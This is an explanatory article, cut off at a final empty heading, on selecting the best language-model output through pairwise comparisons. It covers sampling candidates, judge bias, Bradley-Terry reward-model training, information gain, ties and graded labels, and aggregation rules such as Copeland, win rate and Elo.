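# Choosing the Best Model Output by Pairwise Comparison: Sampling, Aggregation and Reliability

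## What is pairwise comparison of model outputs, and what is it used for?

Pairwise comparison of model outputs is a way of finding the best of several answers that a language model has written to the same prompt. A judge, who may be a person or another model, picks the better of two answers at a time, and a rule combines these picks to choose a winner. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it writes by sampling. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Comparison is useful because, for most prompts, nobody can write a formula that identifies the good answers. Developers also collect comparisons over thousands of prompts to train a second model that can score answers no person has read.

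### The four steps

Suppose someone asks a model why the sky is blue and wants two sentences fit for a ten-year-old. The first step is to sample candidates, the rival outputs to one prompt. Four runs of the model might give these (the example is invented):

- A is correct but leans on the phrase "Rayleigh scattering" without explaining it.
- B says in two plain sentences that air scatters blue light more than red.
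- C claims that the sky reflects the sea, which is false.
- D gives the same explanation as B but takes six sentences over it.

The next step is to choose which pairs to compare. N candidates make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so four make 6, ten make 45 and a hundred make 4,950. Comparing every pair takes little effort with four candidates but usually a lot with a hundred, so the choice of pairs starts to matter.

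The judge then compares the candidates in pairs. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), the judge is a model that can pick the first candidate, pick the second, or state no preference. It can state no preference because both candidates may be right or both wrong, and forcing a choice would only add noise. Model judges also tend to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the system presents each pair in both orders and, if the two verdicts conflict, chooses between them at random. Human judges often get a finer scale. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". In the sky example, suppose the judge prefers B to each of the others, D to A and C, and A to C.

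The last step combines the results. B has three wins, D two, A one and C none, so the person who asked receives B. Other rules need fewer comparisons. The one in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffles the candidates, compares the first two, and then compares the winner with the next candidate until none remain, which takes N−1 comparisons for N candidates. If the order is A, B, C, D, then B beats A, C and D in turn, and three comparisons select the same output as all six. However, a single wrong verdict against B eliminates it, whereas the full set of six includes other results that can offset the mistake.

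### Picking an answer now, or training a model to score answers later

Best-of-N means generating N candidate outputs for a prompt and keeping the one judged best. The comparisons serve only to choose the answer to that prompt.

The other use is to collect comparisons as training data, in which case the winner of any particular comparison matters little. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers sampled summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, had human evaluators compare them in pairs, and trained a reward model on the choices. A reward model takes a prompt and a single candidate and returns a numerical score. Developers often build one from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. OpenAI used the same approach on a larger scale for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In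 *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The reward-model dataset had about 33,000 training prompts.

A trained reward model stands in for the judge. Its main job has been in reinforcement learning, where a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. But it can also do best-of-N, by scoring each candidate once and keeping the top one, and here the two uses meet. The experiments in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward models on comparisons and then had them choose among eight candidates for each of 1,000 held-out prompts. Old comparisons thus decided which answer won on prompts outside the training data. (Two further reward models graded the chosen answers, so the result concerns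 agreement with those models and not directly with people.)

### What "reliable" means in each case

A best-of-N procedure can be judged by how often it picks the true best candidate and how much quality it loses when it misses. Suppose the true qualities in the sky example, on a ten-point scale, are 9 for B, 8 for D, 6 for A and 1 for C. Picking D or C is a miss either way, but picking D loses one point and picking C loses eight. A random pick would average 6, so perfect selection gains three points over chance, and picking D gains two.

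*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures the share of the possible gain over random choice that a judge captures. On 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each, one model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but the judge captured only 21.0% of the possible gain. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts tend to get better answers than others, but knowing this doesn't help a judge choose among four answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27.

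Reward models are usually judged by their pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the candidate that the judge preferred. Guessing gives 50%. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that each had one fitting answer and three that suited some other reader. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%. The highest best-of-4 accuracy, which requires the right answer to outscore all three rivals, was 49.27%, against 25% for guessing. Best-of-4 accuracy has to be lower because one wrong comparison is enough to spoil the pick, and it would be only about 34% if the three comparisons were independent. Higher pairwise accuracy does not guarantee higher best-of-4 accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that results on the second version of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, correlate better with best-of-N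 performance than results on earlier tests do.

Accuracy on new pairs also depends on how much the judges agree with each other. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labeled each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that as a practical upper bound for models trained on such labels, and its own model reached 65.68%. A model could exceed this bound, though. If 83% of experts favored the same side of every pair, two random experts would agree only about 72% of the time, but a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a random expert 83% of the time. Still, when judges disagree this much, no reward model will come near 100%, so 70% accuracy may be a better result than it looks.

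### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from verdicts to scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley-Terry model, in which each candidate has a hidden score $r$ and the chance of being preferred depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the margin. Suppose B, the best answer in the sky example, scores 2, D scores 1 and C scores −1. The margin between B and D is 1, so the judge should prefer B with probability 1/(1+e⁻¹), or about 73%. The margin between B and C is 3, which raises the probability to about 95%. If two candidates have equal scores, the probability is 50%. Each extra point of margin multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

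*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several independent arguments that lead to this formula, including that it is the simplest model under plausible constraints, on an explicit measure of simplicity. These arguments make it a sensible default, but they don't show that real judges behave this way. Under the formula, the chance of a mistake falls almost to zero as the margin grows, whereas a tired or careless person can get even an obvious pair wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which caps the probability of a correct verdict at 95% however large the margin.

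### From the formula to the training loss

The loss for training a reward model follows in a few lines. Write $r_\theta(x, y)$ for the score that a reward model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives to candidate $y$ on prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z)$ for $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In one comparison, call the preferred candidate $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the model assigns to the verdict the judge in fact gave is

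$$\sigma(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)).$$

If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Good parameters make that product large. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximizing into minimizing, which is how programmers like to state the problem. Averaged over $n$ comparisons, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

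A reward model that scores B one point above D gives a probability of 0.73 that the judge prefers B. If the judge did prefer B, the comparison adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the sum. If the judge preferred D, it adds 1.31. Training pushes the preferred output's score up and the other's down, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite verdict: 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Surprising labels therefore move the scores most, whether they are informative or wrong. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a verdict for each output, which pulls the two scores together.

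When the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, this reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two candidates' features (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The independence assumption needs some care in practice, because the 36 comparisons from one ranking of nine outputs overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled such comparisons into one dataset, the InstructGPT reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt in the same training step fixed this.

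### Why only score differences can be learned

Adding 10 to every score in the sky example gives B a score of 12 and D a score of 11. The margin is still 1, so the judge should still prefer B 73% of the time. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets of scores, because the constant cancels in every term of the loss. The same is true if a different constant is added for each prompt, because both candidates in a comparison answer the same prompt.

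This is harmless for best-of-N, where only the order within a prompt matters. But if an answer about the sky scores 5 and an answer about taxes scores 3, the comparisons alone don't show that the first answer is better. Four poor candidates can also have the same margins as four excellent ones, so the winner may still be bad. Developers set the zero point by convention. OpenAI, for example, shifted its reward model's scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged zero.

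### Where the method comes from

Pairwise comparison is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that the same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. If an observer prefers one specimen 55% of the time, the two must be close, and if 99% of the time, they must be far apart. These proportions can therefore be converted into distances on a scale, though Thurstone noted that its zero point is arbitrary. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found similar inconsistency when ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time.

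Thurstone's scale is based on the bell curve. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version with the simpler formula above in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. Bradley recounts in *Paired Comparisons* that its early uses were mostly in food technology, marketing research and sports. Chess ratings work on much the same principle.

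Machine learning adopted pairwise comparison later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern approach to two groups that independently proposed learning behavior from preferences in 2011. Christiano and colleagues then showed in 2017 that it worked with large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and chose the better clip in three to five seconds on average. The system learned a reward model from these choices while training the program to score well on that model. In the first work to apply the approach to language models, in 2019, people chose among four completions, and later projects switched to pairs, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023).

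### Why ask for comparisons and not scores?

An alternative to pairwise comparison is pointwise scoring, in which the judge marks each candidate without seeing the others. The usual reason for preferring comparisons is that people find them easier, though Christiano and colleagues reported this only for "some domains". There is some evidence that comparisons are also faster. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators took a median of 1.92 minutes to make a comparison and 4.73 minutes to score with a rubric, a list of set criteria.

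A second argument for comparisons is that they cancel out a judge's general severity. Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens, which would inflate two separate scores but not change which specimen the judge prefers. He also saw the opposite effect, in which one unusually fine specimen makes its neighbor look worse than it is. So the claim that comparisons pick better outputs than scores do needs testing.

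## How much does a single comparison tell you?

A yes-or-no verdict gives at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and usually much less. How much it gives depends on which pair the judge sees and what the verdict is for.

### Close pairs reveal most about the margin

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much one observation can reveal about an unknown number. Here the unknown number is the margin $d$ between two candidates. The observation is the verdict $y$, which is 1 if the judge prefers the first candidate and 0 if not. Under the Bradley-Terry model the first candidate wins with probability $p = \sigma(d)$, so the log-probability of the verdict is

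$$\ell(d) = y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

As $d$ grows, $p$ rises at a rate of $p(1-p)$, and with this the slope of $\ell$ simplifies to $y - p$, the difference between the verdict and its expected value. A steep slope means that the verdict strongly favors some margins over nearby ones. Slopes can be positive or negative, so Fisher information is the average of their square:

$$I(d) = E[(y-p)^2] = p(1-p).$$

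Information from independent comparisons adds up, so after $n$ comparisons the standard error of the estimated margin is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. The last column below shows how many comparisons are needed to reduce it to half a point.

| Margin | Chance that the better candidate wins | Fisher information | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 20 |
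| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 |

Comparisons between closely matched candidates are the most informative, because the verdict hardly depends on the exact margin once one candidate is far ahead. Going from a margin of 3 to 4 raises the chance of winning only from 95% to 98%, whereas going from 0 to 1 raises it from 50% to 73%. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess champion playing a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

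The judge's mistakes make it possible to estimate how far apart two candidates are. A judge who never erred would prefer the better candidate every time, whether the margin was 0.1 or 3, so the verdicts would show only the order. However, the estimate depends on the mistakes following the Bradley-Terry pattern, and near-ties are the pairs most easily decided by something other than quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The imbalance was especially large among "slightly better" verdicts, at 18.5% against 14.8%. Annotators may have favored the second position, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.

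### An even chance is not always informative

Fisher information leaves out what is already known. If hundreds of earlier verdicts on a pair have split evenly, the next one is as unpredictable as a coin toss and teaches almost nothing. Expected information gain takes prior knowledge into account. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the candidates' true scores, $\theta$, from seeing the verdict:

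$$\text{EIG} = H[\theta] - E_y\big[H[\theta \mid y]\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Nobody knows the verdict in advance, so the calculation covers both possible verdicts and weights each by its probability, as in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (2020). Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

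$$\text{EIG} = H[y] - E_\theta\big[H[y \mid \theta]\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the verdict. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if you knew the true scores, because the judge is noisy. The difference is how much you can expect to learn about the scores from the comparison.

Take two pairs in which each candidate seems to have a 50% chance of winning. In the first pair, earlier evidence has already established that the candidates are equally good. The verdict has 1 bit of uncertainty, but all of it is noise, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. In the second pair, one candidate is far better and nobody knows which. The first candidate's chance of winning is either 0.95 or 0.05, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The verdict again has 1 bit of uncertainty, but someone who knew the true scores would face only

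$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits},$$

so the gain is about 0.71 bits. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Whichever candidate wins, the probability that it is the better one rises from 50% to 95%, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty out of the original 1.

A rule that scores pairs only by how unpredictable the verdict is gives these two pairs the same score. Houlsby and colleagues point out that such rules can repeatedly select the noisiest questions.

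Suppose the current belief about the margin between two outputs is a bell curve with variance $v$. A comparison adds about $p(1-p)$ to the precision $1/v$, where $p$ is the probability that the first output wins, so the expected gain is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + v\,p(1-p))$ bits. The gain is therefore larger when the outputs are closely matched and when the margin is more uncertain. Comparing a pair with an expected margin of 1 and a variance of 0.5 gives more than three times as much information as comparing a pair with an expected margin of 0 and a variance of 0.1. *Hybrid-MST* (2018), which calculates the gain separately for each pair, also finds high values where the scores are similar or their difference is very uncertain.

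A reward model computes scores from features of the text, so a comparison provides information only about the features in which the two candidates differ. When the score is a weighted sum of features, Shen and colleagues account for this by multiplying $p(1-p)$ by a matrix built from the difference between the two candidates' features. Two copies of the same answer each have a 50% chance of being preferred, which maximizes $p(1-p)$, but their feature difference is zero, so the label provides no information.

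### What repetition buys

One remedy for a noisy verdict is to ask again and go with the majority. Suppose a judge is right about a pair 60% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a margin of about 0.4, and suppose that the errors are independent. A majority of 25 comparisons is right when at least 13 of them are:

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{25-k} \approx 0.85.$$

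Making 24 extra comparisons raises the accuracy from 60% to 85%, but a judge who is right 95% of the time would still do better with one comparison, because each of that judge's verdicts provides more information. If either candidate is equally likely to be the better one, the expected information gain from a single verdict is 0.029 bits when the judge is right 60% of the time and 0.71 bits when the judge is right 95% of the time, about 25 times as much.

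For a general rule, let $p$ now be the chance that the judge is right. In $n$ comparisons, the number of correct verdicts exceeds half by $n(p-0.5)$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. If the excess has to be $z$ standard deviations, then

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}.$$

A majority that is right 95% of the time requires a $z$ of about 1.64.

| Chance that one verdict is right | Comparisons for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
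|---|---|
| 70% | about 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |
| 51% | about 6,800 |

When the judge's accuracy $p$ is near 50%, $p(1-p)$ barely changes, so the number of comparisons needed grows as $1/(p-0.5)^2$. A drop in accuracy from 60% to 55% halves the judge's advantage over guessing and roughly quadruples that number.

Verdicts on a near-tie therefore give the most information about the size of the margin, even though near-ties are also the pairs where it is hardest to establish which output is better. A standard error of half a point is small enough to show that a margin of 3 is above zero, but far too large to show the same for a margin of 0.1. In best-of-N, this difficulty matters less than the table suggests, because the pairs that need the most comparisons are usually those where a mistake matters least. If margins reflect quality, halving the margin quadruples the number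 of comparisons needed but halves the loss from choosing the worse output.

Voting removes errors that vary from one comparison to the next, but no number of votes will remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### The value of a comparison depends on the goal

Suppose four candidates have true qualities of 9, 8, 3 and 2. The person choosing knows which two are strong but not the order within either pair, and the judge picks the better of two candidates one point apart 73% of the time. Comparing the two strong candidates gives 0.16 bits of information, and so does comparing the two weak ones. The two comparisons are equally useful for learning all the scores or the full order.

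For someone who wants only the winner, comparing the two strong candidates is more useful than comparing the two weak ones. Choosing randomly between the strong candidates gives an expected quality of 8.5. Comparing them and choosing the preferred one raises this to 0.73 × 9 + 0.27 × 8 = 8.73. Comparing the weak ones leaves it at 8.5, because neither result would change the choice.

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) shows the same pattern in a theorem on the number of comparisons needed to find the best $k$ items when earlier results can guide the choice of pairs. For $k=1$, the number is of the order of a sum with one term per item. Each losing item adds one over the square of its distance from the winner, and the winner adds one over the square of its lead over the runner-up. The sum does not include the distance between two poor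 items. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, similarly include the candidate that currently looks best in each comparison.

The knowledge gradient is the expected improvement in the final choice from one more comparison. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to ranking every item. In the paper's example, A and B are almost certainly the best two of five items, but each is equally likely to be first. E has done badly against the others but has never been compared with C, so the model's default belief gives C and E about even chances too. A rule that seeks the most uncertain pair may choose C and E, although E's other results suggest that C would win, and comparing A and B would do more to settle the ranking.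 In the paper's simulations, however, the uncertainty rule recovered rankings best at low to moderate noise, and a knowledge-gradient rule did better only at the highest noise levels.

Learning the outputs' scores is harder than learning their order. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves this for scores that are weighted sums of features. When verdicts are free of error and the pairs arrive at random, a modest number of comparisons is enough to predict new verdicts. But for many ways of drawing the pairs, no manageable number recovers the weights, because very different weights can produce the same verdicts. Noise can make even prediction intractable. In the paper's worst case, every pair is a near-tie, every label is almost random, and the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.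 Near-ties are the best pairs for measuring a margin, but a dataset of only near-ties would be a poor guide to which output wins.

### What ties add

The simplest addition to a yes-or-no verdict is a third answer, "about the same". *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older versions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow ties. Rao and Kupper's version subtracts a fixed amount from each candidate's margin before calculating its probability of winning, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If that amount is 0.69, evenly matched candidates tie a third of the time, and candidates with a margin of 3 tie about 7% of the time. A tie is therefore evidence that the margin is small. This setting also raises the Fisher information of a comparison at a margin of zero from 0.25 to 0.30, the maximum for any setting.

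Throwing ties away can also distort the scores. In the same example, a candidate with a margin of 1 wins 58% of its comparisons and loses 16%. Discarding the ties raises its win rate to 79%, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula converts into a margin of 1.3. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyzes this kind of bias and proposes a correction. In the other version, by Davidson, the odds of a win against a loss are the same as in the ordinary model, so discarding ties wastes information without inflating the margins. Inflated margins do no harm in best-of-N, where only the order counts. A tie between the two leading candidates can save effort, since either is an acceptable choice.

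### What graded answers add

Many datasets also record how much better the preferred candidate is. In the standard model of graded answers, the judge perceives the margin with some random error, and fixed cut-offs turn that perception into "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Suppose there are six grades, three in each direction, with cut-offs at 0, ±1.5 and ±3. At a margin of 0, the Fisher information is then 0.31, compared with 0.25 for a bare verdict of which candidate is better. At a margin of 3, it is 0.28, compared with 0.045. In theory, grades therefore add little information for close pairs and much more for lopsided ones, where a bare verdict provides almost none.

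That calculation assumes that everyone applies the same cut-offs consistently, which people don't. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators graded most pairs on a six-grade scale of this kind. Their agreement was 0.489 on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues offered no tie option, to make annotators look harder for differences. They averaged the three most similar grades for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even these grades were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Under either of the tie models above, some of the discarded pairs would have been evidence of a small margin.

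The researchers then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using three losses. Two of the losses used the grade $m$, which was 1, 2 or 3. The scores are percentages on RewardBench. The last column is for reward models that were first trained to predict helpfulness ratings of single answers.

| Loss | Use of the grade | Trained on comparisons only | Trained on ratings first |
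|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | Subtracts $m$ from the score difference | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | Multiplies the loss by $m$ | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Scaling, which in effect counts a "much better" pair three times, added about one point in both cases. The margin loss, which pushes the scores of such a pair further apart, added 0.3 points in one case and nothing in the other. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so chance could move one of these scores by about half a point, and the gain from scaling is modest evidence at best. The plain loss had already benefited from the grades, though, because the researchers had used them to remove doubtful pairs.

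Both of these losses set the effect of each grade by hand. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead learn the cut-offs from the data together with the scores. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on HelpSteer2 made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 with the plain loss. The average margin of its wrong verdicts was also much smaller, at 0.50 instead of 3.83, but models trained with different losses may score on different scales, so the error count is the safer comparison.

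The new method's advantage over other losses that use grades was less clear. Across twelve combinations of training data, base model and benchmark, the best version of the new method had the highest average in seven, and one of the simpler losses did in four. The exact grade may not matter much. When the researchers shifted anywhere from a quarter to all of the labels by one grade, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels.

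Another approach is to read a grade as a share of votes. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that answer. The loss then gives a weight of 0.75 to that answer being preferred and 0.25 to the other. If such labels are right on average, finer grades leave the expected loss unchanged but make it less noisy. In the experiments, reward models became more accurate as the labels went from two levels to three, to five and finally to the exact probability. Including some tied pairs also helped, even with the total number of pairs held fixed. A single annotator can't supply exact probabilities, so these results are better evidence for the theory than for how useful people's grades are. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference but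 ignored the finer distinctions, merging the top two levels and discarding the rest.

How far annotators agree may be a better measure of preference strength than the grades they state. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to give larger margins to pairs with stronger preferences. The paper used a dataset in which four people had judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. Using these stated grades to measure strength raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over the plain loss, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points and matched the plain loss with about 30% fewer pairs, though each pair still needed four people to judge it. Response time, which tends to be shorter when a preference is strong, did not help on this dataset, perhaps because the annotators were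 also filling in other questions.

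## How are comparison results combined into a winner?

When one candidate wins every comparison, as B did in the sky example, any sensible rule picks it. When verdicts conflict or some pairs have been compared more often than others, different rules can pick different winners, so the choice of rule can determine which answer the user gets.

### Counting wins

The simplest rule picks the candidate with the highest win rate, which is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a round-robin, where every pair is compared equally often, the win rate estimates a candidate's average chance of beating a rival. Voting theorists call this average the Borda score.

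Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each opponent it beats in a majority of their comparisons, whether by 51–49 or 100–0, and half a point for each draw. The candidate with the most points wins.

The Condorcet winner is the candidate that beats every other candidate in a majority of their head-to-head comparisons. Copeland's rule always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, because no other candidate can beat all of its opponents. Win rate sometimes picks a different candidate, and some sets of comparisons have no Condorcet winner.

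### Fitting Bradley-Terry scores

Another approach is to find the Bradley-Terry scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times candidate $i$ beat candidate $j$, let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times they met, and let $p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$ be the chance that the scores give $i$ of winning. The log-probability of the verdicts is the sum of $w_{ij}\log p_{ij}$ over all ordered pairs. Its slope with respect to $r_i$ is

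$$\sum_j \big[w_{ij}(1-p_{ij}) - w_{ji}\,p_{ij}\big] = \sum_j w_{ij} - \sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

At the maximum the slope is zero, so the best scores give each candidate an expected number of wins equal to its actual number.

No general formula solves these equations directly, but a simple loop does. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which applies the method to research proposals, writes $s_i = e^{r_i}$, starts all candidates at the same value and repeats the update

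$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}/(s_i+s_j)}$$

until the values stop changing. Here $w_i$ is the candidate's total number of wins, with a tie counting as half.

In a round-robin, Bradley-Terry scores and win rates always rank candidates in the same order, because a higher score means more expected wins, and each candidate's expected wins under the fitted model equal its actual wins. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four model judges compare every pair of summaries from eight systems. For each judge, the two methods' rankings agreed equally well with human rankings.

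Bradley-Terry scores become useful when some outputs face stronger opponents than others. Suppose E wins 70% of its comparisons with G, F wins 50% of its comparisons with H, and H beats G 90% of the time. E has a higher win rate than F but an easier opponent. If G's score is set to 0, E scores 0.85 and F and H both score 2.2, so F ranks above E even though the two were never compared. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that counting rules do not use such indirect evidence.

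### Elo ratings depend on the order of matches

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the Bradley-Terry curve but update after every comparison. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, A's expected result is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A's rating then changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A larger $K$ makes each comparison change the ratings more. A Bradley-Terry margin of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

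Suppose A and B both start with an Elo rating of 1,000, $K$ is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. B's win then earns 17.5 points because B was rated lower, so B finishes at 1,001.5 and A at 998.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit to both results rates A and B equally in either order.

Elo gives recent results more weight, which makes sense for chess players because their strength changes. The text of an answer doesn't change, so the effect of match order is noise. Smaller rating updates and repeated passes through the results in random order reduce this noise. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the results at once, then converts the scores to the Elo scale. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses Elo ratings from a round-robin when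 reinforcement learning needs a score for every candidate, and a knockout when the goal is only to find the best one.

### A case where the rules disagree

Take four new candidates. A beats B, C and D with probability 0.55 each, B beats C and D with probability 0.9 each, and C and D are evenly matched. This could happen if A were a poem and the others were essays. Judges might be split over whether they wanted a poem at all but agree that B was the best essay. In a long round-robin the results approach these values:

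| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Copeland points | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bradley-Terry score (C and D set to 0) | 0.65 | 1.34 | 0 | 0 |

A is the Condorcet winner and wins by Copeland's rule, while B wins by win rate and by Bradley-Terry. A is the right choice if the goal is an answer that a majority would prefer to each alternative in a head-to-head comparison, and B is right if the goal is the answer that does best against a typical alternative.

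However, B wins only because the weak candidates, C and D, are included. Without them, A beats B 55–45 under every rule. Poor candidates can likewise change the winner of a best-of-N procedure that happens to sample many of them.

### The same preferences with different sampling

If A and B meet a hundred times as often as any other pair, with all the probabilities unchanged, the Bradley-Terry scores become 1.06 for A and 0.88 for B, with C and D still at 0, so A now comes first. A takes first place once A and B meet more than seven times as often as the other pairs.

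B's win rate also falls, from 0.75 to 0.46, because nearly all of its comparisons are now against A. Averaging B's separate win rates against its three opponents gives 0.75 again. Copeland's rule picks A under both schedules.

Devoting most of the comparisons to the two leading candidates is a sensible way to find a winner, but it creates this kind of imbalance in the schedule.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why the scores move. Let $p$ be the true chance that one candidate beats another and $\hat p$ the chance that the fitted scores imply. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals

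$$L = C + Z\; E\left[\,p\log\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}\,\right],$$

where $C$ and $Z$ do not depend on the scores. The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when $\hat p = p$ and grows as the two move apart. The average runs over the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair meets, whatever the result. When no set of scores fits every preference, training therefore finds the closest fit and cares most about the pairs that meet most often.

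The two fits in the example show the trade-off:

| Pair | True chance | Fit to the round-robin | Fit when A and B meet 100 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 33% | 55% |
| A beats C or D | 55% | 66% | 74% |
| B beats C or D | 90% | 79% | 71% |

The first fit predicts the wrong winner between A and B, which adds 0.10 to its total divergence. When all six pairs have equal weight, its total is 0.23, the lowest possible for any set of scores, compared with 0.39 for the second fit. If the A–B pair counts a hundred times, the first fit's total rises to about 9.9, while the second's stays at about 0.4.

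More data of the same kind does not remove this error. In a simulation, Pukdee and his coauthors trained one set of models on preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry formula and another on preferences that did not. The same scores fit both kinds of preferences best, and with 131,072 comparisons, both sets of models came close to those scores. But the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second.

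Xu and colleagues found that rankings of whole models also depend on which pairs are compared. A common shortcut is to compare every model with one fixed baseline. When they used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin and Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

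### When do scores fit exactly?

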